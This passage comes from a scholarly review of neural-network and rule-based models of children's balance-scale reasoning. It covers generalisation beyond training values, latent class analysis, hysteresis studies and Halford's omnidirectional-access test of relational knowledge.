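Earlier claims that networks had reached Rule IV therefore need restating. The networks scored as high as someone using the torque rule might, but on a test that someone using addition would usually pass. Their scores do not establish that they were adding, because other mixtures of weight and distance can also produce high scores. Even the 2009 model's "genuine" torque rule is defined by its answers, and counts as genuine if it generalises to conflict problems that addition cannot solve.

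### New combinations and new values

The 27 torque problems kept out of training also help test whether the network has stored a table of its training problems instead of learning the torque rule. Such a table would have no entries for these 27 problems.

But each of the 27 problems was a new combination of familiar values. Training can include two weights, five weights, the first peg and the third peg without including the problem that combines them. A system that has learned something about each value separately may be able to solve that problem. It could not solve a problem with six weights this way if training never went beyond five.

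McClelland's network has no input unit for six weights, and if one were added, its connections would start out small and random. In the logarithmic network that gets all 625 problems right, a connection strength of zero represents one weight, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The network would therefore treat six weights much like one. Given six weights on the second peg on the left and two on the second peg on the right, it would confidently output "right side down", although a five-year-old who compares only the weights gets this problem right.

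In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) made this a general objection to networks that psychologists offer as an alternative to rules. McClelland's network is one of his main examples. Marcus uses "training space" to mean the set of inputs made up entirely of feature values that appeared in training. A new combination of familiar weights and distances lies inside this space, but a sixth weight lies outside it if that weight has its own unit. Networks trained by backpropagation sometimes generalise within the training space, depending on the details, but Marcus argues that they can't generalise outside it.

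His argument rests on the training formula given earlier, which multiplies each change to a connection by the activation of the sending unit. If an input unit is always at 0 during training, its connections never change. Further training on one to five weights therefore leaves a sixth unit's connections unchanged, and adding hidden units doesn't help.

Marcus demonstrated the problem on a simpler task, in which a network with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units had to copy strings of ten binary digits. After training on all 1,024 strings, it copied them correctly. He then trained a network only on strings ending in 0. Given a string that ended in 1, it copied the other digits but still gave 0 for the last. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples or the number of hidden units and layers made no difference. He points out that the network's inference was consistent with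 its training, in which the last digit was always 0, but was not the inference that people make.

The copying task is harder for the network than the balance scale because it also requires an untrained output unit to give a new answer. Errors at one output unit don't change the connections into another. On the balance scale, every training problem trains both output units, and the same three outcomes are enough for any number of weights. The central argument of *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003) concerns functions that give a different output for every input, such as copying. The balance scale is not such a function, so only the part about untrained inputs applies to McClelland's network, but an untrained input is enough to prevent the network from handling a sixth weight.

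How damaging this is depends on what people can do. Marcus assumes that people understand balance problems with any number of weights or pegs, though he cites no experiment. His assumption seems safe for easy problems, such as six weights against two at equal distances. But most people do not use the torque rule even on small scales, so it would be a mistake to infer that most extend it to larger ones.

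### What number-like inputs change

Elman (1998), in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, replied that such failures should be expected. He compared an input unit that was never active in training to a kind of perception that an animal has never had. Cats that grow up without seeing horizontal stripes do not develop neurons that respond to horizontal edges, and people can't see infrared. Elman also argued that networks do not require each item to have its own unit. Modellers choose this code deliberately to make learning harder, since it contains no information about which items are alike.

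The comparison with cats doesn't fit the balance scale very well. A child who sees six weights for the first time is not using a new sense, and the sixth looks just like the other five. But this supports Elman's other point. If six weights are as foreign to McClelland's network as infrared light is to people, it is because of the input code McClelland chose.

The networks of Shultz and colleagues use a different code, with one unit for each side's weight and one for each side's distance. The unit for the left weight, for example, takes the value 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Six weights on one side are then entered as a 6 on a unit whose connections have already been trained. Marcus uses this code and the code with one unit per value to explain when his argument applies. With one unit per variable, a simple network can extend a function such as copying or doubling to any number after very few examples.

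A network that can receive a new value can still give the wrong answer, though. Suppose the illustrative network received weights and distances as numbers and computed the same differences as before. For ten weights on the first peg on the left and one weight on the sixth peg on the right, the torques are 10 and 6, so the left side goes down. The differences in weight and distance are 9 and −5, both large enough to take the hidden units almost to their limits of 0 and 1, so the two influences nearly cancel. The outputs are 0.51 and 0.49, and the network answers "balance", which neither the torque rule nor the addition rule would give.

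Marcus cites a 1997 experiment in which people extended linear, quadratic and exponential functions beyond the range they were trained on, but the network in the study could not do so adequately. Whether a number-like code is enough therefore depends on the function and on the rest of the network.

A network that receives numbers doesn't have to learn their order. Marcus argues that if a network generalises only because someone chose its input code carefully, its success is due more to the code than to the learning. He regards using one unit per variable as a way of building rules over variables into a network, not as an alternative to them. His objection matters if the aim is to show that a mind can do without such rules, but it matters less if the question is whether this network, including its input code, handles six weights correctly.

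Researchers still disagree about similar tasks in which a network has to learn whether two things are the same. Shultz and Bale (2006), in *Neural networks discover a near-identity relation to distinguish simple syntactic forms*, report networks that generalised both inside and outside the range of their training sentences. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) explains that results of this kind may differ because an algorithm's ability to judge pairs containing letters it never met in training depends on how it receives its inputs and how it is trained.

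A claim about new values on the balance scale should therefore include the input code, the range of training values and the test values. Larger values also make better test problems, because the torque rule and the addition rule can then give opposite answers by wide margins. With ten weights on the first peg against four on the fourth, the torques are 10 and 16 but the sums are 11 and 8, so a wrong answer can't be explained by nearly equal torques.

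### Finitely many answers fit many rules

Adding test problems with larger values rules out some substitute rules but never all of them. The philosopher Saul Kripke made the general point in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) with an invented operation called "quus". Quus gives the sum of two numbers if both are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, all their past answers fit quus as well as addition. Kripke asked what makes it true that this person meant addition all along, when their past answers cannot show it.

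One substitute for the torque rule compares torques if no peg number or number of weights is greater than 5, and compares weights otherwise. It gives the right answer on all 625 problems because none of them has a number above 5. Six weights on the first peg against two on the fourth would expose it, because the substitute predicts that the side with six weights goes down, but the side with two does. The same rule with a limit of 6 would still pass this test, and for any set of test problems, a limit at or above the largest number in the set would pass too.

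A rule like this is implausible for a person but less so for a network. Marcus's copying network learned something similar, copying every digit except the last. The logarithmic network with an untrained unit for six weights is another example, since it answers correctly with up to five weights but is badly wrong with six.

A set of test problems can rule out a rival rule only if the rival and the torque rule give different answers to at least one of them. The test designer therefore has to think of the rival first or include problems varied enough to catch it by luck. For years, the standard tests did not distinguish the torque rule from a rule that adds weight and distance instead of multiplying them, even though addition is a fairly obvious alternative.

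## Rules or graded functions: what the pattern of errors shows

The philosopher W. V. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that the rule guides. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it correctly, as the law of falling bodies describes a falling stone. For Quine, a rule guides behaviour only if it causes the behaviour and the person knows the rule and can state it. He was writing about grammar, where two different grammars can count exactly the same sentences as well formed. A speaker's sentences then fit both, so we cannot tell from the fit which grammar guides the speaker, if either does.

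Conforming to the torque rule is fit, and using it is guidance. Quine requires that someone guided by a rule be able to state it, which is too strict here because a child may use a rule without being able to put it into words. Psychologists have mostly looked for signs of guidance in people's errors instead. Siegler's Rules I and II depend only on which side has more weight or distance, not on how much more. Someone who uses such a rule should do equally well on all problems of the same type, and their answers should change abruptly when they adopt a new rule. If people instead combine weight and distance in a graded way, their errors should depend on the amounts of each, and their answers should change gradually.

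### Errors that depend on the size of the difference

Ralph Ferretti and Earl Butterfield (1986), in *Are Children's Rule-Assessment Classifications Invariant across Instances of Problem Types?*, found that children answer more accurately when the two torques differ more, which is called the torque-difference effect. For example, one distance problem has three weights on the second peg against three on the third (torques 6 and 9). Another has three on the first peg against three on the fifth (torques 3 and 15). Rule I gives "balance" for both and Rule II gives the right answer to both, so neither explains why the second should be easier.

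The size of the torque differences can change which rule a child seems to use. Shultz and colleagues report that in Ferretti and Butterfield's data, the share of children aged 6 to 11 classified as using Rule IV varied from 5% to 37% depending on the size of those differences.

Some wrong rules also do better when the torques are further apart, so the effect might come from children who use one of these. Shultz and colleagues calculated how often two such rules give the right answer. One is the addition rule, and the other is the "critical dimension" rule, which goes by whichever of weight and distance differs more between the two sides, and by weight if they differ equally. With up to five weights and five pegs, the addition rule is right on 64% of problems when the torques differ by 1 and 92% when they differ by 4. The critical dimension rule is right on 75% and 96%. Both are right on all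 problems with larger differences. Neither rule accounts for the effect, because children kept improving over a much wider range and the effect appeared even among those who otherwise answered by weight alone.

Researchers have disagreed about how wide the range is. *Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task* and *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* both attribute the effect to problems with extreme torque differences. Schapiro and McClelland read the same published results as showing that accuracy rises at every level.

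Even an effect at every level would not exclude rules, because something graded may decide when a child applies a rule. The model in *Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task* (2003), by Hedderik van Rijn and colleagues, is more likely to detect larger differences in distance. It uses distance fully when the difference is above a threshold and not at all when it is below. Schapiro and McClelland object that the modellers put in the developmental changes in sensitivity by hand, whereas in a network they come from learning. This is a fair point about what the model explains, but it doesn't show that children lack rules.

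### Letting people give graded answers

The usual three answers don't show gradations in a person's judgement, because a person answers "left side down" whether they imagine a slight tilt or a steep one. Friedrich Wilkening and Norman Anderson (1982 and 1991) therefore used versions of the task that allow answers on a continuous scale.

A researcher can use such answers to see how a person combines weight and distance. Moving the weights on one side from the first peg to the third raises the torque by 4 if there are two weights and by 8 if there are four. Someone who multiplies should change their answer about twice as much in the second case, while someone who adds should change it equally in both. Someone who uses Rule I should not change it at all. According to Schapiro and McClelland, a weighted combination of weight and distance described the answers better than Siegler's rules did,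 and the influence of distance grew gradually with age.

This is the most direct evidence for graded functions, because researchers don't have to infer gradation from right and wrong answers. But the format may encourage the kind of judgement it measures. A child who would compare only the weights in a three-way choice might start to consider distance when asked for an amount.

### A network that grows

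Shultz and colleagues (1994) offered their cascade-correlation model as a mechanism that produces both the stages and the torque-difference effect. Each network starts without hidden units, and its four inputs, which take numbers, connect directly to two output units. Learning then alternates between two phases:

1. The program adjusts only the connections into the output units, until the error stops falling.
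2. It trains a pool of candidate hidden units so that their activations rise and fall with the error that remains. It installs the best candidate, freezes that unit's incoming connections and returns to the first phase.

Training began with 100 problems, and the program added one more in every epoch of the first phase. Each problem had a 90% chance of being an equal-distance problem. Eleven of the 16 networks went through Siegler's four stages in order, though the researchers used a lenient standard for the fourth. The networks recruited 24 hidden units in total, and 13 of these recruitments came with a quick move to a later stage. Adding a hidden unit, which is a discrete event, can therefore change a network's answers rapidly even if the network has no rule.

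To test for the torque-difference effect, Shultz and colleagues gave the networks sets of problems with torque differences of 1, 2 to 5, 6 to 9 and 10 to 20. Error was smaller for larger differences, both halfway through training and at the end. They say they saw this in the networks before they read Ferretti and Butterfield's paper, so they did not build the model to produce it. Larger differences in the input push the hidden and output units further from their neutral values, which makes the outputs more clear-cut. Shultz and colleagues report that McClelland's network can show the effect too, although its input code does not represent amounts.

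The effect runs in the same direction in the networks as in children, but its size can't be compared because the researchers measured the networks' squared error, while Ferretti and Butterfield measured how often children were right.

### Sorting people by their answers

Latent class analysis, the main statistical tool on the side of rules, assumes that every person belongs to one of a few classes. Within a class, everyone has the same probability of answering a given problem correctly, and one answer doesn't affect another. The probability of a whole set of answers is then:

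P(answers) = Σ over classes [share of people in the class × Π over problems P(answer, given the class)]

A program searches for the class sizes and probabilities that make the observed answers most likely. Researchers repeat this with different numbers of classes and keep the number that fits best after a penalty for complexity. They then name the classes themselves, interpreting a class as Rule I if its answers are right on weight problems and wrong on distance problems.

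Schapiro and McClelland reprint the classes that Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas estimated from a six-problem test. Four of the problems, three on distance and one on weight, are enough to show the method.

| Class | Share of children | P(correct) on each distance problem | P(correct) on the weight problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule I | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Rule II | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| "Rule 0" | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

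Suppose a child gets the weight problem and the first two distance problems right but misses the third. For Rule II, the product is 0.39 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.98, or about 0.031. For Rule I it is 0.52 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.0002, and for "Rule 0" it is about 0.0003. Rule II contributes 98% of the total, so the child almost certainly belongs to that class. For a child who gets only one distance problem right, the same calculation gives 66% for Rule I, 23% for Rule II and 11% for "Rule 0".

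Neither child answered exactly as a rule prescribes. The analysis treats the second child as a doubtful case, most likely a Rule I child who slipped, and has no category for a child who is partly sensitive to distance. If sensitivity to distance varied smoothly from child to child, the program would still sort the children into classes, which is partly why Schapiro and McClelland object to the method. They also show how much the results depend on the researcher's choices. Jansen and van der Maas estimated classes separately for this test and a similar one later in the session, and found that the Rule II class shrank from 39% to 32% of the children, although the children's scores had improved. If the first test's classes are applied to both tests, Rule II grows from 39% to 50%. If the second test's classes are used instead, it grows from 24% to 32%.

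The method can still give unexpected results. In 1997, Jansen and van der Maas analysed the answers of 484 pupils in grades 7 and 8. They found classes that looked like rules, including some that Siegler had not proposed, but no class that used the torque rule. Models of this kind did not fit the answers of McClelland's network, so the network doesn't answer like a group of people who each follow a rule with occasional slips. McClelland had not said that it did, but the pupils' answers could be described this way, which counts against the network as a model of those pupils.

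Jansen and van der Maas (2002), in *The Development of Children's Rule Use on the Balance Scale Task*, extended the work to about 800 children. Alongside Rules I, II and IV, they found the addition rule and a "smallest distance down" rule, in which a child who sees equal weights on both sides picks the side with the smaller distance. They count behaviour as following a rule only if it is regular and consistent and changes discontinuously. According to Schapiro and McClelland, Jansen and van der Maas concluded that only the changes from Rule I to Rule II and to Rule IV met these conditions. Thomas, Richardson and colleagues, in *Modelling individual variability in cognitive development*, also describe the 2002 results as a steep change from Rule I to Rule II, followed by gradual and overlapping changes.

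### Looking for a sudden jump

The change from Rule I to Rule II became the test case. Jansen and van der Maas examined it in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II* (2001) with the cusp model. This model comes from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems in which a small, smooth change in a cause can produce a jump. Such systems often show hysteresis, which means they jump forward at one point and back at another, as a stiff light switch does when someone pushes it slowly up and then slowly down.

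The study tested 314 children aged 6 to 10 with pictures of scales. In its main series of nine problems, both sides held equal weights, while the difference in distance grew from one peg to five and then shrank back to one. A Rule I child should answer "balance" throughout, and a Rule II child should always choose the side with the greater distance. The useful evidence comes from children who start with "balance" and switch as the difference grows. In a control series, the difference stayed at three pegs and only the shade of the weights changed.

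| Pattern | What the child does as the difference shrinks again | Main series | Control series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | keeps choosing the greater distance | 26 | 9 |
| Hysteresis | returns to "balance", but at a smaller difference than the one that prompted the switch | 7 | 0 |
| Graded ("Maxwell") | returns to "balance" at the same point | 11 | 0 |

Another 100 children answered "balance" throughout, and 102 always chose the greater distance. The remaining 68 showed other patterns or left some answers blank. The evidence about how children change therefore comes from 44 of the 314 children.

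The 26 sudden jumps are weaker evidence of discontinuity than they seem, because nine children also jumped in the control series, where the distances never changed. Those children may have noticed distance after seeing the same kind of problem several times. Hysteresis is better evidence because it never occurred in the control series, and supporters of the rule view have treated it as sufficient. But only seven children showed it, and for three of them the two switching points were only one peg apart. The 11 graded patterns are what one would expect from children who notice large differences in distance but not small ones.

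Jansen and van der Maas also found that scores on the six-problem test clustered where Rules I and II predict, with relatively few in between. They did not find a fifth sign that the cusp model predicts, since children were no more consistent with five weights on each side than with one.

### A graded network with the same signs

Schapiro and McClelland gave most of the same problems to McClelland's network, leaving out those with a sixth peg. Its scores clustered much as the children's did, so clustering is no evidence of rules. But the network could not show hysteresis or a sudden jump, because its connections stayed fixed during the test and it always answered the same problem the same way.

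They then made two additions. One was noise, a small random amount added to each unit's net input. The other was a gain for each pair of hidden units, which stands for the attention a child pays to weight or to distance:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−gain × net input))

Both gains start at 1. After each problem, the program treats the network's own answer as if it were correct and adjusts the gains to make the outputs more decisive:

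new gain = old gain + Σ (error term of hidden unit × its net input)

Like the children, the network gets no feedback on the true outcome. After a "balance" answer, the program sets equal outputs as the target, which slightly lowers the gain for distance. An answer that favours one side raises this gain.

The illustrative network from the earlier worked example shows the effect. Suppose its distance connections are at 48% of full strength, each side has five weights, and the distance is greater on the right. The table shows how much the right output exceeds the left, ignoring noise. The network answers "right side down" when this difference is more than 0.333.

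| Difference in distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain fixed at 1 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Answer | balance | balance | right | right | right | balance | balance |
| Gain adjusted | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Answer | balance | balance | right | right | right | right | balance |

The network gives the graded pattern when its gain is fixed. If the gain can adjust, the gain for distance has risen to about 1.15 by the time the difference returns to two pegs. That is just enough to change the answer, which produces hysteresis even though no output changes abruptly.

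Schapiro and McClelland tested 30 networks at 56 points in training, for a total of 1,680 tests. Hysteresis appeared in 2.0% of the tests (compared with 2.2% of the children), sudden jumps in 5.2% (8.3% of the children) and the graded pattern in 5.5% (3.5% of the children). All three were rare in the control series.

Half of the 26 children who jumped did so when the difference rose from one peg to two, as expected if they were already fairly sensitive to distance. But 11 children switched only at four or five pegs and then kept choosing the greater distance as the difference fell back to one. None of the networks jumped at four pegs, the largest difference their scale allows. Children and networks also differed in their test scores. Of 54 children who started with the typical Rule I score and improved, 31 moved to a score between the two rules, and 20 went straight to the typical Rule II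 score. In the networks, 89% of such improvements ended at a score between the two. Schapiro and McClelland accept that some children may have changed from one explicit rule to another.

They also chose this mechanism after trying others. When the program changed the connections instead of the gains during the test, the networks showed hysteresis and sudden jumps but did worse on the later test, while the children did better. The good match therefore partly results from selection, and it doesn't establish that children adjust their attention in this way. However, one graded system that produces hysteresis is enough to show that hysteresis does not require a rule.

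### Rules that nobody had seen

Quinlan and colleagues used latent class analysis to identify unfamiliar rules in cascade-correlation networks, and took these rules as evidence against the networks as models of children.

Shultz and Takane (2007) replied in *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task* that the method tends to produce small classes that are unreliable and hard to interpret. They documented this in networks, artificial data and studies of people, and argued that researchers should discount such classes. They also complained that researchers preoccupied with diagnosing rules ignore phenomena that rules don't explain.

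The rejoinder *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task* (van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen, 2007) pointed out that Siegler's scoring resembles a very restricted form of latent class analysis, in which the researcher fixes the classes beforehand, so going back to his method would not avoid the problem. It also reported simulations in which latent class analysis reliably detected small classes.

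Both sides seem to have been partly right. Hofman and colleagues describe a later simulation by Dandurand and Shultz in which the analysis found the correct number of classes and assigned people to them correctly, but estimated answer probabilities very imprecisely for classes of about 20 people. A small class may therefore be real even if there is too little data to determine what rule its members follow.

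Another objection from van der Maas and colleagues, which doesn't depend on counting classes, is that networks have trouble with balance problems. McClelland's network got these wrong when it favoured one side of the scale. Errors on balance problems are a useful sign that a system is weighing the two sides against each other instead of detecting that they are the same.

A network's apparent rules also depend on details of its design. Thomas and colleagues trained networks like McClelland's, but without separate hidden units for weight and distance, and calculated which rule best described their answers as training went on. With one hidden layer, the networks passed through Rule III and the addition rule on the way to Rule IV. With three hidden layers, they skipped both. Slower learning delayed the changes without altering their order. The sequence of rules describes how the networks' answers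 changed, and it also depended on the output format. When the researchers added a third output unit for "balance", networks with one or two hidden layers began at Rule I and never got beyond Rule II.

### Children under two sets of conditions

Hofman and colleagues (2015) compared the two views statistically on two sets of data. The first was paper-and-pencil data from 779 children in Jansen and van der Maas's 2002 study. The second came from Math Garden, an online practice program with a 20-second limit, immediate feedback and rewards for correct answers. Their main analysis of these data used 566 children.

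In the rule-based latent class model, members of a class have the same chance of success on all problems of one type. In the hybrid latent class model, this chance can also depend on the torque difference. The rule-based model fitted the paper-and-pencil data better, while the hybrid model fitted the online data better. Most children who took the paper test belonged to a class that resembled a known rule. None of the four online classes matched Siegler's Rules I, II or IV, and many children did not fit clearly into any class.

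Hofman and colleagues also estimated a graded function for each child:

θ = α × (right weight − left weight) + (1 − α) × (right distance − left distance)

The child answers "right side down" if θ is above a personal threshold *C*, "left side down" if it is below −*C*, and "balance" otherwise. The parameter α is the importance of weight relative to distance. With a threshold near 0, the function gives the same answers as Rule I when α = 1 and the same answers as the addition rule when α = 0.5. Some of the rules are therefore special cases of the function, and the dispute is about how children's values of α are distributed. If children use rules, the values should cluster at a few points. If children differ only by degree, the values should spread around a single peak.

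On the paper test, 36% of the children had an α of 1, which means distance had no influence on their answers to conflict problems. Most of the others were spread around 0.5. Online, only 4% had an α of 1, and the large majority were near 0.5.

Problems also became easier as the torque difference grew, even when the difference was fairly small. This contradicts the earlier view that only extreme differences matter. The effect was much stronger online than on paper.

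They suggest that time pressure, feedback and rewards lead children to rely on a different process. Their data can't confirm this, because the online children were also younger on average, and most had already practised the task, often on hundreds of problems. But if they are right, whether children use rules on the balance scale depends on how they are tested.

### How far error patterns can go

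A graded system can imitate a rule as closely as one likes. The hardest unbalanced problem for the logarithmic network described earlier is four weights on the fourth peg against three on the fifth. Strengthening its output connections beyond the original 25 and −25 multiplies the net input to each output unit by the same factor.

| Strength of output connections | Output for the correct side on the hardest problem | Outputs on a balanced problem |
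|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 250 | 0.9996 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

With strengths of 25, a little noise in the output units would produce a torque-difference effect, sometimes changing the answer to the hardest problem to "balance" but not affecting answers to problems with very different torques. With strengths of 250, the same noise would not change the answers, so the effect would disappear, even though both networks have the same units and do the same calculation. Schapiro and McClelland make the general point that connectionist models can approximate a rule-based system's behaviour to any degree of accuracy.

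Someone who has only discrete rules can also produce graded errors by misjudging distances, losing concentration or switching between rules more often when the difference is small. We can therefore use error patterns to choose only between particular versions of the rule and graded-function accounts that specify where the errors come from. For example, a child who strictly follows Rule I or Rule II could not produce the graded pattern that 11 children showed in 2001, and McClelland's original network could not produce the hysteresis that seven showed. In response, supporters of rules added a threshold for noticing distance to their model, and supporters of graded functions added an adjustable gain to theirs.

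Some rules produce identical errors. In the "buggy" rule, a child imagines sliding one stack along the beam until both are the same distance from the fulcrum, and adds or removes one weight for each peg it passes. This gives the same answers as adding weight and distance on each side, so answers alone can't show which of the two rules a child is using. Response times might, because sliding a stack one peg at a time should take longer when it has further to go. Thomas and colleagues report that studies of children's response times have favoured the buggy rule over the addition rule. Schapiro and McClelland say that their network can give the same answers as either rule, but that it would not predict the response times that go with actually using one.

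## The omnidirectional-access test and why McClelland's network fails it

The choice of problems and the pattern of errors both concern one kind of question, in which a child or a network is given two weights and two distances and has to say which side goes down. Someone who understands the scale should also be able to answer questions that give the outcome and ask for one of the inputs, such as how many weights on a given peg on the right would balance two weights on the fourth peg on the left. Halford and colleagues count this ability, which McClelland's network lacks, as part of knowing a relation.

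### The definition and its source in databases

Omnidirectional access is the ability to supply any one missing component of a relation. Halford and colleagues illustrate it with mother-of(woman, child), whose components are the two people and the name of the relation. The query mother-of(woman, ?) yields "child", mother-of(?, child) yields "woman", and ?(woman, child) yields "mother-of".

On the balance scale, the outcome takes the place of the name, and predicting it is only one of five kinds of question with one component missing.

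The idea comes from relational databases, which store facts as rows in tables. Edgar Codd, the computer scientist who proposed them, defined a small set of operations on these tables. Halford and colleagues get omnidirectional access by combining two of these operations. "Select" returns the rows that meet a condition, and "project" returns chosen columns.

They illustrate this with a table called Taller, whose rows are (John, Mary) and (Mary, Tom). To find out who is taller than Mary, one selects the rows with Mary in the second column, which leaves (John, Mary), and projects the result onto the first column, which leaves John. To find out whom Mary is taller than, one uses the first column for the condition and the second for the answer. Any column can serve either purpose, so the table has no direction.

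### Finding a missing weight

Suppose there are two weights on the fourth peg on the left, and some unknown number of weights on the second peg on the right. Selecting the rows that fit this description from the table of 625 problems leaves five:

| Left weight | Left distance | Right weight | Right distance | Torques | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 and 2 | left down |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 and 4 | left down |
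| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 8 and 6 | left down |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 and 8 | balanced |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 8 and 10 | right down |

If the scale balances, only the fourth row remains, and projecting it onto the right weight gives 4. If the right side goes down, the answer is 5. If the left side goes down, three rows remain and the answer is the set {1, 2, 3}.

The answer can be a set of weights, so the missing weight is not a function of the other four components. Halford and colleagues point out that mother-of(woman, ?) could likewise yield a child, a toddler or a teenager.

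Most questions about a missing right weight have either several answers or none. With weights and distances from 1 to 5, there are 375 such questions, 125 for each outcome:

| Outcome given | No right weight fits | Exactly one fits | Several fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 76 | 49 | 0 |
| Left down | 27 | 27 | 71 |
| Right down | 37 | 11 | 77 |
| Total | 140 | 87 | 148 |

The definition starts from an instance that holds and removes one component, so it doesn't cover the 140 questions that no weight fits. For example, balancing five weights on the third peg on the left would take 3.75 weights on the fourth peg on the right. A database would return an empty set for these questions, which seems the right answer.

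Reversed questions need to be chosen as carefully as ordinary ones, because someone who adds weight and distance can often answer them too. In the worked example, the left side's sum is 6, so the addition rule gives 6 − 2 = 4 for "balanced", which is correct, and it also gives the right answers for the other two outcomes. Of the 49 "balanced" questions that have an answer, the addition rule gets 45 right. One of the four exceptions has four weights on the first peg on the left and an unknown number on the second peg on the right, where balancing the torques takes two weights but the addition rule gives three. Some of the questions without an answer also help to tell the rules apart. For example, the addition rule gives 4 where the torque rule requires 3.75.

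### Associations and relations

Phillips, Halford and Wilson first made the argument about McClelland's network three years earlier, in the conference paper *The Processing of Associations versus the Processing of Relations and Symbols* (1995). They contrasted two ways of storing knowledge and used the balance scale as their example.

An association is an ordered pair in which the first member brings up the second. A rabbit runs when it sees a fox, but running doesn't make it think of a fox. An associative system can add pairs, delete them, and produce the second member when given the first. The members can have parts, so (2, 4, 4, 2) → balanced is a single association.

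An associative system needs more pairs to answer questions in other directions. Phillips and colleagues use the example that John loves Mary. An associative system needs one pair to answer who loves Mary, another to answer whom John loves, and a third to answer how John and Mary are related. A relational system needs only the row (loves, John, Mary). For the balance scale, an associative system likewise needs five pairs for each of the 625 combinations, or 3,125 in total, while a relational system needs 625 rows. The relational system stores less but needs more processing, because it has to match each part of a question to the right column.

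Phillips and colleagues classify feedforward networks, in which activation runs only from input to output, as associative systems. Training such a network amounts to adding and removing input-output pairs. They accept that these networks can generalise to some combinations of inputs that were not in their training, but this differs from generalising to the other questions that the same relation answers.

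Their reasoning uses the simplest case, a relation that pairs *a* with *b*. This relation gives two functions, one from *a* to *b* and one from *b* to *a*. In general *a* and *b* have nothing in common, so training a feedforward network on the first function doesn't help it learn the second.

### The verdict on McClelland's network

McClelland's network has no input for the outcome and no output for a weight or a distance, so it can't be given four of the five kinds of question. Activation only runs from input to output, so switching on the output unit for "left side down" would not affect any other unit.

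This is why Halford and colleagues deny that the network has relational knowledge, although they agree that it accounts for important findings about people. Their conclusion follows from the network's design rather than from an experiment, so it would be the same even if the network answered all 625 problems correctly.

Someone could give the network more units, for example five inputs for each missing or known component and five outputs for the right weight. This would remove the obstacle in the wiring, but the argument about *a* and *b* would still apply, because the new connections would start out random and the network would have to learn the reversed questions from examples of their own. Jenkins's variant shows this on a small scale. Before his network could report which side had the greater distance, he had to add output units and train them, even though every problem already contained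 both distances. (A program could also try all five right weights on the original network and keep those that give the required outcome, but then the program would be doing the search.)

The verdict therefore includes two claims. The narrower one is that this network can't answer reversed questions, which is obvious from its wiring. The broader one is that networks of this kind don't gain the other abilities by learning to predict the outcome. This second claim is based on a general argument about unrelated symbols, but the parts of a balance problem aren't unrelated in that way.

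### Why a child sets the standard

Halford and colleagues justify the test by comparing the network with a child. They would be "unwilling to attribute understanding" to a child who could say whether the beam would balance but could say nothing about which weights and distances would make it balance or tip. Phillips and colleagues were more cautious in 1995, saying they would hesitate to credit such a person with *complete* understanding. Under this weaker version, McClelland's network could still understand part of how the scale works.

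They also argue that the test is realistic, since researchers have asked people reversed questions. Both papers cite a 1984 study by the psychologists Surber and Gzesh. As Phillips and colleagues describe this type of assessment, participants see a weight at some distance on one side and must give the weight or the distance on the other side that would balance it.

This shows that it is reasonable to ask people reversed questions, but not that people who can predict outcomes can usually answer them. Neither paper reports how many of Surber and Gzesh's participants answered correctly, how old they were, or whether the same people did well in both directions. Halford and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that adults rarely use the torque rule without being taught it, so many adults would presumably give wrong weights for some reversed questions. But unlike McClelland's network, they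 could at least try to answer.

The questions that Phillips and colleagues describe also cover only one of the three outcomes, a balanced scale. At most one weight balances the scale, so a person can answer by calculating a single number. The answer to "Which weights would let the left side go down?" is a set, which makes that question a better test of the difference between a relation and a function.

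Most studies of people on the balance scale have not asked reversed questions. For instance, Zimmerman and Croker (2014), in *Cognitive Dynamics on the Balance-Scale Task*, tested 154 university students on 144 different problems, and the students could only choose "left" or "right". A study like this collects the same kind of answer from people as McClelland collected from his network, so it provides no evidence about whether the students had omnidirectional access.

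### A model that passes

Halford and colleagues favour the tensor-product model, a type of neural network that has omnidirectional access by design, so they don't claim that neural networks in general lack relational knowledge. Phillips and colleagues propose a tensor-product model for the balance scale that links five lists of numbers, one for the outcome and one for each of the two weights and two distances.

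A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of axes, such as a list, which has one, or a grid, which has two. The model can be built with one-unit-per-value coding, which represents two weights as (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the fourth peg as (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying every number in the first list by every number in the second gives a 5 × 5 grid, called the outer product of the two lists. It contains a single 1, where the row for two weights meets the column for the fourth peg. Extending this to the right weight, the right distance and the outcome gives an array with five axes and 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 1,875 cells. For two weights on the fourth peg against four on the second, the only cell that contains a 1 is (2, 4, 4, 2, balanced).

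Each of the 625 combinations that hold gives an array of this kind. Their sum has a 1 in 625 cells and a 0 in the rest.

To retrieve a missing component, the network multiplies the content of each cell by the activations of the four known components and adds up the results along the axis of the unknown one. For a missing right weight, the calculation is:

activation for right weight *w* = Σ T(*a*, *b*, *w*, *d*, *o*) × A(*a*) × B(*b*) × D(*d*) × O(*o*)

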